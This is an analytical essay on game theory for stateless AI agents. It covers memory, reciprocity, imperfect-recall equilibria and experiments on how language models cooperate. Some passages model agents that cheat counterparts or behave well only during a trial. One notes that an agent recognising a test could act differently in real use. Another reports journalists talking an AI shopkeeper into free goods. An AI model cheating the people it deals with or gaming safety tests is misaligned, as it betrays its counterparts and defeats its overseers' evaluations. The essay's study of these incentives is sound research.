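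Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shopkeeper ran on newer models and had customer records and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. A second agent acted as chief executive. After its arrival, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of giveaways by half. But the chief executive also tripled refunds, doubled store credits and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

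One of the most effective changes, according to Anthropic, was requiring Claudius to check a new product's price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting either. A rule like this improves the stateless part of the policy because an instance needs no memory of past rounds to follow it. Customers had also grown tired of pressing for deals, and several changes overlapped, so the results don't show how much the customer records contributed. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later tested both setups and still found ways to get free goods. The project nonetheless grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

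### When the side without memory comes out ahead

All these examples favour the side with records. Simulations by Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, sometimes favour the side without them. The stage game was the donation game, a form of prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit of 1. The simulations compared three kinds of player:

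- An unconditional player has no memory and uses one probability of cooperating.
- A reactive player remembers the other side's last move and uses two probabilities.
- A memory-1 player remembers both sides' last moves and uses four.

Both players started with random strategies. At each step, one of them drew a new strategy at random from those its memory allowed and compared its long-run payoff with that of the old one. If the new payoff was higher by d, the player switched with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). At β = 100, the main setting, a player would adopt an improvement of 0.05 more than 99 percent of the time. Schmid and colleagues ran a billion such steps for each pairing and averaged the payoffs:

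| Cost c | Unconditional against memory-1 | Memory-1 | Unconditional against reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.289 | 0.370 | 0.235 | 0.375 |
| 0.3 | 0.116 | 0.147 | 0.086 | 0.156 |
| 0.5 | 0.052 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.060 |
| 0.7 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | −0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The unconditional player beat the memory-1 player at costs of 0.5 and above, but lost to the reactive player at every cost. In the donation game, the player who cooperates less earns more than the other. The payoffs imply that at a cost of 0.1, the unconditional player cooperated in about 40 percent of rounds and the memory-1 player in 33 percent. At a cost of 0.7, they imply that the unconditional player cooperated less than the memory-1 player, in about 5.4 percent of rounds compared with 6.0 percent.

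When cooperating gives up a lot of payoff, players do best with a strategy that almost always defects, and such a strategy is easier to find at random when it has fewer probabilities to draw. An unconditional player draws only one, which has a one-in-ten chance of being below 0.1. A memory-1 player draws one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and all four fall below 0.1 only once in 10,000 tries. A memory-1 player can defect often without meeting this condition, but most randomly drawn memory-1 strategies cooperate at middling rates.

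Schmid and colleagues tested this explanation by giving every player four random numbers and making the unconditional player use their average. Averages are rarely extreme, and the unconditional player lost its advantage at every cost. When the unconditional player used the most extreme of the four numbers instead, players with less memory kept an advantage. The advantage was greatest when payoffs had less influence on learning. At β = 10 and a cost of 0.6, the unconditional player averaged 0.187 and the memory-1 player averaged 0.047. The unconditional player also beat the reactive player.

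The simulations are consistent with the theorem that always defecting is a best reply to any stateless policy in the prisoner's dilemma. A memory-1 player can also always defect, but random search takes a long time to find that strategy. A record-keeper that works out its best reply doesn't need this search. The unconditional player revises its probability of cooperating by comparing payoffs, unlike a deployed model with fixed instructions. It is more like a supplier whose managers keep adjusting the model's instructions, and such a supplier may benefit from having only one number to adjust.

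The stateless player also earns little when it wins. With the cost of cooperation at 0.5, both sides earned about 0.05 a round, although mutual cooperation would have given each of them 0.5. Two memory-1 players averaged 0.135 against each other, and two unconditional players only 0.010. Pairs with more memory do better together, but a player with less memory can often invade a population of players with more, which Schmid and colleagues call a memory dilemma.

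### Exploitation as a teacher in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, a memoryless player that keeps learning can benefit from being exploited. In one version of Odd and Even, the hider has no memory, the guesser remembers the last pick, and both gradually adjust their strategies to raise their own payoffs. If neither player had a memory, their strategies would circle around the equilibrium, where each picks odd and even equally often, without reaching it. If both had the same memory, their strategies would move away from it. *Memory Asymmetry Creates Heteroclinic Orbits to Nash Equilibrium* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2023) showed that when only one player has a memory, strategies that start close enough to certain equilibria converge to them.

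A simple case shows why. Against a guesser who says "odd" with a fixed probability g, the hider's average payoff is −(2g − 1)(2y − 1). For any given g this is a straight line in y, so the hider always gains by moving towards one extreme, until the guesser changes direction. Now suppose the guesser has learned to repeat the hider's last pick. It then says "odd" with probability y, and the hider's payoff becomes

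−(2y − 1)².

This curve peaks at y = 1/2, where the hider gets 0, its security level. Any imbalance now lowers the hider's payoff, so the hider always has an incentive to move back towards even odds.

*Global Behavior of Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Games with Memory Asymmetry* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2025) proves that in this game the memoryless player reaches even odds from any starting point. Whenever its odds are uneven, the other player gets better at exploiting it, and once the exploitation is strong enough, its odds move towards equilibrium. In simulations with four actions per player, the memoryless player usually converged as well. The exception was a game whose only equilibrium left some actions unused, where only the player with memory converged. The conjecture that such learning always leads to equilibrium in zero-sum games remains open.

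A memoryless player keeps making the same mistake unless something changes its odds in response to its losses. If a deployed model picks odd 60 percent of the time and nobody revises its instructions, a guesser who always repeats the model's last pick wins an average of 0.04 a round. A guesser who has worked out the odds from a log says "odd" every time and wins an average of 0.2.

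## What one instance should choose when it cannot tell which round it is in

The packaging supplier's managers set the odds for every instance at once. But an instance can also reason about an order before answering it, and may try to work out what it alone should do. It cannot tell whether this is the first order or the two hundredth, or whether the other instances will reach the same conclusion. Economists argued over a small version of this problem in the 1990s.

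### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's example of absentmindedness, a driver in a bar plans the trip home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). A driver who passes both ends up at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and at either exit the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed one.

A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never exits gets 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is

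4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders. Under this plan, every trip reaches the first exit and two-thirds of trips reach the second, so three-fifths of all arrivals at an exit are at the first. Suppose the driver believes that a new probability p would apply here and at any later exit. The expected payoff is then

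(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. The driver wants to drop the plan after learning only that they have reached an exit, which was certain to happen. Following this advice would be a mistake, because a driver who continues with probability 1/3 averages only 1. The only probability that survives this kind of review is 4/9, which averages about 1.19.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry denied that there was any paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit decides only what to do there and must take the action at the other exit as given. Suppose the driver will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, and so has a 3/5 chance of being at the first exit now and a 2/5 chance of being at the second. Exiting now earns (3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 1.6 on average. Continuing earns 2 on average from the first exit and 1 from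 the second, or (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6. Since both choices earn the same, the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied that this was one reasonable assumption among several. They asked what "mysterious psychic process" would convince a driver that changing course at this exit is no evidence about what he will do at the next, where the circumstances will be identical. They also criticised Itzhak Gilboa's proposal to treat the driver as two independent agents, each equally likely to act first. That game has an extra equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, giving an average payoff of 2, more than any single driver can achieve.

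The question of whether one decision can change without the others has a firmer answer for a language model than for the absent-minded driver. Because all instances share the same weights and input, a line of reasoning that changes the probability of cheating in one instance changes it in all of them. One instance in a hundred may still decide to cheat, but the stateless policy already includes that 1 percent chance. A lone deviation, in which only one instance departs from the policy, needs a cause that the others don't share, such as a fault or tampering. In a policy change, all instances switch to a different rule together.

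### Causal and evidential equilibria

A driver who follows causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, and so treats the choices at other exits as fixed. A driver who follows evidential decision theory judges an action by what they should expect on learning that they have taken it, and so assumes they make the same choice at every exit that looks like this one, including any already passed.

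Tewolde and colleagues (2024) turn the two theories into tests of a policy. Both tests measure the policy's expected payoff, as calculated before the game starts.

- A policy is an evidential equilibrium if the player cannot gain by changing its odds at one information set, with the change applying every time it meets that set.
- A policy is a causal equilibrium if the player cannot gain by changing its action on a single occasion while following the policy on all others.

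In the causal test, the player doesn't know which occasion it is in, so it adds up the gain from a single switch over all possible occasions, weighting each by the probability of reaching it.

Let U(p) be the expected total payoff of a stateless model that cooperates with probability p. The evidential test requires that U(p) be at least U(q) for every other probability q. The sum in the causal test equals the slope of U at p, so a policy with p between 0 and 1 passes the causal test if U is flat at p. Always cooperating passes if the slope at p = 1 is not negative, and always defecting passes if the slope at p = 0 is not positive. Mathematicians call such points stationary points, or Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points when the variables have limits.

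Every optimal policy is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. Tewolde and colleagues credit this result to Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. Neither statement holds in reverse. Suppose a driver gets 6 for leaving at the third exit, which leads home, and 0 for any other outcome. A driver who always exits gets 0. Continuing once would only take them to the second exit, where they would leave and still get 0, so always exiting is a causal equilibrium. It is not an evidential equilibrium, because continuing with probability 1/2 at every exit yields 0.75 on average.

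An evidential equilibrium can be worse than the best policy when the model meets more than one kind of enquiry. Suppose the supplier earns 2 if its model quotes boxes and tape both in centimetres, 1 if it quotes both in inches, and 0 if the units differ. Always using inches is an evidential equilibrium, because changing the unit for boxes alone or tape alone would lower the payoff to 0. With only one kind of enquiry, the evidential equilibria are exactly the optimal policies.

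Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in which each player passes a test of the causal kind. Evidential equilibria may not exist when there is an opponent. Consider the supplier that directs each of two callers to one of two gates while a thief waits at one gate. If the model and the thief both choose north with probability 1/2, deliveries succeed a quarter of the time, and changing a single answer cannot improve on that. Always answering "north" would raise the rate to a half, so the evidential test rejects the even split. But the thief would then always wait at the north gate, the model would want to switch to south, and the thief would follow, so they never reach an evidential equilibrium.

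### Weighing the possible rounds

An instance that doesn't know which round it is in also needs a rule for judging how likely each round is. Philosophers discuss such rules through the Sleeping Beauty problem. An experimenter tosses a fair coin, wakes Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erases her memory of the first waking. Thirders hold that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because over many repetitions about a third of wakings would follow heads. Halfers say 1/2, because she already knew she would be woken and so learns nothing new about the coin when it happens.

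The driver who thinks three-fifths of arrivals are at the first exit is reasoning like a thirder. The trip was worth 4/3 on average in the bar, but he values it at 1.6 when he reaches an exit, because he counts trips that pass two exits twice. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed a consequence: at an exit, such a driver would refuse an offer of 4/3 for the trip, though it had seemed fair in the bar.

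The belief rule has to match the decision theory. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives an example that fits the supplier. A coin toss decides whether the model receives an enquiry once or twice, in identical words. Answer A earns 5 if the enquiry comes once and nothing if it comes twice. Answer B earns 2 each time if the enquiry comes twice and nothing if it comes once. Before the toss, always answering A is worth 2.5 and always answering B is worth 2. But an evidential thirder counts the second enquiry twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. It values A at (1/3) × 5 ≈ 1.67 and B at (2/3) × 2 × 2 ≈ 2.67, so it chooses B.

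A causal thirder counts the copy only when setting the probability, so it values B at (2/3) × 2 ≈ 1.33 and correctly picks A. An evidential halfer counts the copy only when calculating the payoff, and also picks A.

The opposite mismatch is just as costly. Suppose a causal halfer is offered a bet at each enquiry that wins 1.10 if there is only one enquiry and loses 1 if there are two. The halfer considers the two cases equally likely, so the bet looks profitable every time. But a halfer who always accepts wins 1.10 half the time and loses 1 twice the other half, an average loss of 0.45. Piccione and Rubinstein used this bet to argue against one way of forming beliefs.

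Tewolde and colleagues (2023) pair causal decision theory with a general form of thirding, and evidential decision theory with a general form of halving. The two pairs give the same equilibria in games without absentmindedness, so the choice between them matters only for a player that can face the same decision more than once.

### A buyer that has bound itself to grim trigger

Suppose the buyer in the prisoner's dilemma has set its software to play grim trigger and cannot change this rule, and the supplier's model always cooperates. The rule must be fixed because the buyer would earn more by defecting from the start. Each instance of the model counts the supplier's earnings in its own round and in later ones.

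If one instance defects, it earns 5 today. The buyer then defects in every later round, but the later instances don't know what happened and keep cooperating, so they earn 0. The lone deviation doesn't pay if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/5.

If all instances switch to defection, the supplier earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, just as a defector with memory would. Switching therefore doesn't increase the supplier's total discounted payoff if δ ≥ 1/2, the usual threshold for grim trigger.

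Between 2/5 and 1/2, the two tests disagree. At δ = 0.45, the first round has a weight of 0.55 in the average and all later rounds together have a weight of 0.45:

| | First round | Later rounds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All instances cooperate** | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| **Only the first instance defects** | 5 | 0 | 2.75 |
| **All instances defect** | 5 | 1 | 3.20 |

Always cooperating therefore passes the causal test but fails the evidential one. Every round looks the same until someone defects, so the result does not change if the lone defection comes in a later round, and the instance does not need to guess which round it is in.

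The table also separates two parts of the incentive to defect. The first is what a single defection causes, whatever the other instances do. It adds 2 to today's payoff, or 1.10 to the average, but the buyer logs it and every later 3 becomes a 0, which lowers the average by 1.35. The second part depends entirely on the instances choosing alike. If the later instances defect too, each 0 becomes a 1, which adds back 0.45. An instance that thinks all the later ones will follow it with probability r, and that otherwise none will, gains from defecting if 0.45r exceeds the net loss of 0.25, or r is above about 56 percent.

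Under evidential reasoning, an instance expects to lose less by defecting here, because its copies are on its own side and would defect too. People often associate such reasoning with cooperation because a player facing its own copy in a single prisoner's dilemma can expect 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

### Stuck in defection

At higher discount factors, evidential reasoning can instead restore cooperation. If δ is 0.9 and the model, as supplier, always defects against the same buyer, it averages 1.4, whereas it would average 3 by always cooperating.

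Could one instance improve matters by cooperating? In the first round it would give up 2, but the buyer would cooperate for one more round, and the next instance would earn 5 instead of 1. The net gain is 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6. In any later round the buyer is already punishing, so cooperating costs 1 and gains nothing. The first round has a tenth of the total weight, so the expected change is

0.1 × 1.6 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.74.

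An instance that knew it was in the first round would cooperate, but one that cannot tell which round it is in keeps defecting. Always defecting passes the causal test at every discount factor δ below 1. It fails the evidential test when δ is above 1/2, because the instance expects the others to choose as it does. At δ = 0.9, for example, the discounted average payoff is 3 per round if they all cooperate and 1.4 if they all defect.

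The whole curve shows how a supplier can end up in either place. If the model cooperates with probability p, it averages 5 − 2p a round until its first defection and 1 − p afterwards. Its average payoff over the game is

V(p) = (5 − 4δ − 2p + δp²)/(1 − δp).

The slope of V at p = 1 is (5δ − 2)/(1 − δ), which is positive when δ is above 2/5. This is also the threshold for the lone deviation. At δ = 0.45, V falls from 3.2 at p = 0 to about 2.95 near p = 0.75, then rises to 3 at p = 1. All three points are causal equilibria, even though the middle one is the worst policy on the curve.

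Managers who adjust p in small steps, always in the direction that raises profit, will end up at one end of its range. They reach full cooperation only if they start with p above about 0.54 at δ = 0.9, or above about 0.84 at δ = 0.99. A longer future raises this threshold because a model that sometimes defects spends most of a long game being punished, and cooperating during the punishment only costs it money.

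Larger problems have the same difficulty. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested methods for finding policies on 61 problems involving forgetful players. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and a commercial program that tried to find it failed on all but tiny instances. Methods that follow the slope of the payoff scaled much better, but they look only for causal equilibria. A supplier whose policy is a single number, p, can avoid the problem by calculating V for the full range of p.

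In the delegation game, the causal and evidential tests agree. Once the buyer stops ordering, later instances earn 0 whatever their policy, so the threshold of 1/3 applies whether one instance or all of them consider cheating. The supplier's managers can therefore know that honesty earns more without settling the dispute over the driver problem.

### Whose earnings the instance counts

All these thresholds assume that an instance cares about orders it will never handle. If it counted only today's order and reasoned causally, it would compare 5 with 3 and defect at any discount factor. The buyer's log would then not deter it, because the loss from defecting would fall on other instances.

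An evidential instance with the same narrow aim would still cooperate if δ, the chance of another round, were at least 1/2. It would reason that if it defects, earlier instances have probably defected too, and the buyer is already punishing. This is the first round with probability 1 − δ, so defecting earns an expected 5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ today. Cooperating earns 3, as long as all the other instances cooperate.

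Tewolde and colleagues argued in 2024 that an AI agent should judge its choices by their effect on the expected payoff of the whole game. Humans may care more about their current self, but a firm that deploys a model wants each instance to act on the firm's behalf and can write this aim into the model's instructions.

### Punishment that forgetful players cannot soften

Forgetting lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 2/5 because it makes the punishment harsher. A supplier that remembered its own defection would defect again in every later round, which guarantees it at least 1 a round, its security level in the prisoner's dilemma. Instances that don't know about the earlier defection keep cooperating and earn 0. The buyer also gains from carrying out this punishment, earning 5 a round while it lasts.

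Thomadsen and Bhardwaj (2011), in *Cooperation in games with forgetfulness*, found that forgetting can hinder or help cooperation between firms. Forgetful players are worse at punishing others, which makes cooperation harder. But forgetting can also make punishments below the security level credible and limit how much a player can gain by deviating, so forgetful players can sustain cooperation in some cases where players with perfect memory could not.

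For the packaging supplier, where δ = 0.45, this advantage protects cooperation only against a single instance deviating. The managers can still change the instructions for all instances, which would earn them 3.2 instead of 3.

Losing count of the rounds helps in a different way when the game has a known end. Suppose the buyer plays grim trigger for exactly three rounds without discounting. A supplier that could count would cooperate twice and defect in the last round, earning 3 + 3 + 5 = 11. A stateless instance cannot tell which round is last. If it defects, it gains 2 in the current round but lowers the supplier's payoff by 3 in each later round. On average there is one later round, so it expects a net loss of 1. Always cooperating earns 9, compared with 7 for always defecting, and no mixture of the two earns more than 9.

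*The absent-minded prisoner* shows that two rational players can cooperate in a finite prisoner's dilemma if one of them is absentminded for at least three rounds. If both are absentminded, two rounds can be enough. Neither player has to commit in advance, but the result cannot extend to a player that never sees the other side's moves, because the other side can then defect in every round without retaliation, however badly that player keeps count of the rounds.

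### Alice and Bobble

Forgetting can be good for both sides even when the counterpart has made no commitment. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, tell the story of Alice, who has a little money, and Bobble, an investment bot. Alice can walk away or start a free trial. If Bobble misbehaves in the trial, the game ends and Alice gets some compensation. If it behaves, it receives her money and can either invest it honestly or take it. With Alice's money set at 0.1, the payoffs are:

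| | Bobble | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice walks away** | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Bobble defects in the trial** | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Bobble cooperates, then takes the money** | 3 | 0 |
| **Bobble cooperates both times** | 2 | 1 |

Suppose Bobble cannot tell whether the trial is over. If it cooperates with probability p each time, it earns 2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p² on average, which is highest at p = 1. Defecting just once would also leave it worse off on average, because it would lose 2 if this is the trial and gain 1 if it is not, and both are equally likely. Bobble therefore cooperates and Alice trusts it, so Bobble gets 2 and Alice gets 1.

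If Bobble can remember the trial, it will behave during the trial and take the money afterwards. Alice foresees this and walks away. Bobble's payoff falls from 2 to 0 and Alice's from 1 to 0.1, so Bobble's memory hurts them both. A player acting alone could ignore the extra information, so memory would never lower the payoff of its best policy. But Bobble can benefit from ignoring what it remembers only if Alice believes it will do so.

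Bobble stays fully honest as long as taking the money is worth no more than 4. If it were worth 6, Bobble would do best to cooperate three times in four, which would earn it 2.25. Alice would still do better by trusting Bobble than by walking away, but her average would fall to about 0.61.

The packaging buyer could use the same trick by starting with an order it can afford to lose, but this trial order must look like any other. If the model can recognise it from its size, or from a note marked "first order", it can behave well on that order and cheat on the next.

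Safety testing of AI systems relies on similar uncertainty. Tewolde and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that a test in a simulated environment reveals little about an agent that can recognise the simulation. They cite the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected when a car was being tested. An agent that remembered passing its tests could likewise work out that the next task was real.

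### Proving that a model forgets

Alice trusts Bobble because she knows that it forgets. The packaging buyer cannot be sure that the model will forget, because the supplier could add its order book to the prompt at any time without telling anyone.

In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) propose using trusted execution environments to make forgetting credible. These protected areas of a processor keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering a computation, and they let outsiders verify which program is running. A firm could use one to prove that its agent deletes what it has learned. The protection isn't perfect, since researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring its timing and memory use.

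Schlegel and Sun imagine the technology as a pill that a player takes in front of the others. In one example, adapted from the computer scientist Wei Dai, a shopkeeper sells to the same customer on two days. The product is worth the same amount to the customer each day, and the shopkeeper knows only that this value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

If the shopkeeper remembers the first day, a purchase reveals that the customer can pay more. The shopkeeper charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 again if not. Customers foresee the increase, so only those with a value of at least 0.6 buy on the first day. Four customers in ten therefore pay 0.9 over the two days, and three in ten pay 0.3 on the second day only. Average revenue per customer is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45.

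A shopkeeper who forgets the customer overnight charges 0.5 on both days. Half the customers buy twice, so the average revenue per customer over the two days is 0.5. Customers then have no reason to hide their value. A stateless seller gets this benefit automatically, provided its customers know that no one is keeping records on them.

Forgetting can also give a bargainer the advantage that a model gets in chicken by always insisting. In another example, a carpet seller asks for $10,000 and a buyer offers $4,000. Either may really be stubborn, and both waste time pretending to be while they wait for the other to give in. If the seller sees the buyer take a pill that makes the buyer lose track of how long they have been haggling, the seller can no longer change the buyer's mind by waiting. There is then an equilibrium in which the seller accepts $4,000.

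Sometimes forgetting helps only if everyone does it. Schlegel and Sun describe a mafia that extorts a different business every day and kills owners who offer too little, so that later owners will offer more. If only one owner forgets the earlier killings, he gains nothing, because the mafia still wants to frighten the others. If all the owners take a pill that makes them forget, and the mafia sees them do it, another killing would frighten nobody, so the mafia accepts low offers.

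A supplier should still be cautious about proving that its model is stateless. In the prisoner's dilemma, a buyer may be dealing honestly only because it thinks the model might keep records. If the supplier proved that the model keeps none, the buyer would immediately start inventing complaints.

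## How little history restores reciprocity, in theory and in language-model experiments

The packaging supplier could give its model a very short memory instead of keeping the buyer guessing about what the model remembers. Its software could add one line to each day's prompt stating whether the buyer paid in full for the previous order. The model could then play tit-for-tat, and the supplier would have to store only one bit per buyer.

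### One remembered move

A buyer facing tit-for-tat can be in only two situations. The model is about to cooperate if the buyer cooperated last time, and about to defect if the buyer defected. By the theorem of Levínský and colleagues, the buyer has a best reply that depends only on which situation it is in and uses no randomness. If the model starts by cooperating, the buyer therefore has three plans to compare. Their average payoffs per round are:

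- always cooperating: 3
- always defecting: 5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ
- alternating, starting with a defection: 5(1 − δ)(1 + δ² + δ⁴ + …) = 5/(1 + δ)

The alternating buyer gets 5 when it defects against a cooperating model, then 0 when it cooperates against a defecting one. Always defecting is no better than cooperating if δ ≥ 1/2, as with grim trigger. Alternating is no better if 5/(1 + δ) ≤ 3, or

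δ ≥ 2/3.

The alternating plan therefore sets the threshold. At δ = 0.6, always defecting earns the buyer only 2.6 a round, but alternating earns 3.125.

Considering a single defection gives the same threshold. The buyer gains 2 today and can restore cooperation by cooperating tomorrow while the model defects, which loses the buyer 3. Defecting therefore brings no net gain if 2 ≤ 3δ, or δ ≥ 2/3. Grim trigger has a lower threshold because a buyer who defects can never restore cooperation. If the line in the prompt also gave the model's own last move, the model could play grim trigger, so a second bit per buyer would lower the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2.

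If the buyer plays grim trigger and the model plays tit-for-tat, both cooperate in every round, and neither can gain by switching strategies when δ is at least 2/3.

### Forgiving one defection in three

If both sides play strict tit-for-tat and the buyer once underpays by accident, they take turns defecting from then on and average 2.5 each. The model can end this cycle by sometimes cooperating after a defection.

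Let g be the probability that it does. A buyer that defects once still gains 2, but its expected loss in the next round is now 3(1 − g). The defection doesn't pay if

2 ≤ 3δ(1 − g), or g ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ).

The limit on g approaches 1/3 as δ approaches 1. It is about 33 percent at δ = 0.99, 26 percent at δ = 0.9, and zero at δ = 2/3. A patient buyer that always defected would average 1 + 4g, which is at most 3 when g is at most 1/2, so the alternating buyer again sets the stricter limit. If the model forgives one time in three and the buyer plays tit-for-tat, the model retaliates twice, on average, before a feud ends.

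With a two-round record, the model can punish a defection more gently, by defecting with probability 1/3 in each of the next two rounds. This lowers a patient buyer's expected payoff by 2 × 1/3 × 3 = 2, the same as a 2/3 chance of defection in one round. But the extra memory can also make the model too lenient. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so a buyer who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 and 3 in turn and is never punished.

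### Counterparts that remember more

Although the buyer has a complete log and the model has only one line, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* that this imbalance need not matter. For every n, there are strategies that react only to the other side's last n moves, never defect first, and ensure that no opponent gains by defecting, even one with a longer memory.

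The conditions are simplest in the donation game, where a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b. A patient player that remembers one round can cooperate after a defection with probability at most 1 − c/b. If the player counts the defections in the last n rounds, each defection must lower its probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb). With b = 3 and c = 1, a player that remembers two rounds can cooperate with probability at most 5/6 after one defection and 2/3 after two.

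To prove this, Glynatsi and colleagues build on Press and Dyson's result to show that the opponent needs to consider only its own last n moves. This leaves 16 deterministic strategies as possible best replies when n = 2, and at most 256 when n = 3. Many of these are redundant, and in the donation game with n = 2 it is enough to check that the opponent cannot gain by always defecting or by strictly alternating between cooperation and defection. In their simulations of evolving populations, selection strongly favoured the strategies that pass these checks.

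The buyer may even need less memory than the model. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025) prove in *Can I afford to remember less than you?* that in additive games, a player whose opponent reacts to the player's last n moves has a best reply that uses only n − 1 of those moves. A game is additive if each payoff is the sum of one part set by the player's own move and another set by the opponent's. The donation game is additive, so a buyer facing a model with a one-round memory could do its best in that game by always making the same move.

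The packaging dilemma isn't additive, because 5 + 0 is more than 3 + 1. Against tit-for-tat, a patient buyer averages 2.5 by alternating between cooperation and defection, and about 2 by cooperating for half of a long game and defecting for the other half. This is why alternation sets the thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3 above.

In additive games, a simple comparison shows how much the model must react. If it cooperates with probability x after the buyer cooperates and y after the buyer defects, a buyer that always cooperates earns bx − c and one that always defects earns by. Cooperating is at least as good if

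x − y ≥ c/b.

*Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) uses comparisons of this kind to find every equilibrium in which both players use the same one-round strategy. If the gap is exactly c/b, the buyer earns the same whatever it does. With b = 3 and c = 1, a model that cooperates 60 percent of the time after cooperation and 20 percent after defection already gives the buyer a reason to cooperate. A stateless model has a gap of zero, however often it cooperates.

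### What models do with one remembered round

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used prompts that resemble the supplier's one-line record in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. Each prompt described the packaging game's payoffs in neutral terms, called the moves L and R, and gave the outcome of the previous round. They asked each model 50 times what it would do after each of the four possible outcomes, and 50 times what it would do in the first round.

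All five models cooperated every time after mutual cooperation. They differed in how they treated a defection:

- GPT-4o played grim trigger and defected after every other outcome.
- Claude Sonnet 4 defected only if the other side had just exploited it, and cooperated again after mutual defection.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro never cooperated after being exploited, but did so in 21 of 50 replies after mutual defection.
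- GPT-5's strategy was close to Claude's, except that it cooperated in only 27 of 50 replies after it had exploited the other side.
- Llama 3.3 forgave being exploited in 13 of 50 replies, or 26 percent, which is just inside the one-in-three limit.

In an endless game without discounting, no opponent can gain by departing from cooperation with any of the five models. With a 1 percent chance of stopping after each round (δ = 0.99), this remains true only of GPT-4o and Llama. For Claude, the gain from defecting is small. Claude returns to cooperation after each round of mutual defection, so a buyer that always defects gets 5 and 1 in alternate rounds. The buyer's total is (5 + 0.99)/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 301, compared with 300 for cooperating.

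Pal and colleagues then told the models the chance of stopping and raised it from 1 to 50 percent. A shorter expected game should make a player less forgiving, but Claude didn't change its strategy. Llama played grim trigger throughout, which is still an equilibrium at 50 percent, where δ is exactly 1/2. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative, but their strategies were not equilibria at any of these settings.

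Instructions could override reciprocity. When the prompt included the sentence "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five models switched to defecting after every outcome, and only GPT-5 and Llama sometimes cooperated in the first round. A supplier that adds a one-line record therefore also has to check that its other instructions don't stop the model from acting on the record.

### From no history to one round

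Liu and colleagues varied the visible history in games of up to 500 rounds. They tested seven open-weight models, each playing against copies of itself, and ran every setting three times. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three other games:

- In the trust game, mutual cooperation pays 10 each and mutual defection pays 4 each.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep one point or pay it into a pool, which grows by half before they share it equally.
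- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5. Both receive the lower claim, and the lower claimant also takes 2 from the other.

The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves in two of the games when the models reasoned before answering:

| | Dilemma, no history | Dilemma, 1 round | Dilemma, 80 rounds | Trust, no history | Trust, 1 round | Trust, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
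| **Gemma 3 12B** | 2.7 | 100 | 100 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 47.4 | 99.1 | 20.6 | 2.9 | 15.9 | 3.4 |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 3.4 | 82.8 | 7.3 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 36.0 | 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 6.9 |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 54.4 | 100 | 100 | 1.6 | 38.7 | 2.2 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 81.7 | 100 | 85.3 | 14.5 | 21.8 | 34.8 |
| **Qwen2.5 Coder 32B** | 37.2 | 100 | 100 | 5.3 | 100 | 98.3 |

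In the prisoner's dilemma, a single visible round raised every model's cooperation to at least 99 percent, from between 2.7 and 81.7 percent with no visible rounds. Across all the games, one visible round lowered cooperation in four of the 28 combinations of model and game. Gemma fell from 8.2 percent to zero in the public goods game and from 1.4 to 0.1 percent in the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, Llama 4 Scout fell from 35.2 to 0.4 percent and Mistral from 17.9 to 12.0 percent. With two visible rounds, cooperation was higher than with none in all 28 combinations.

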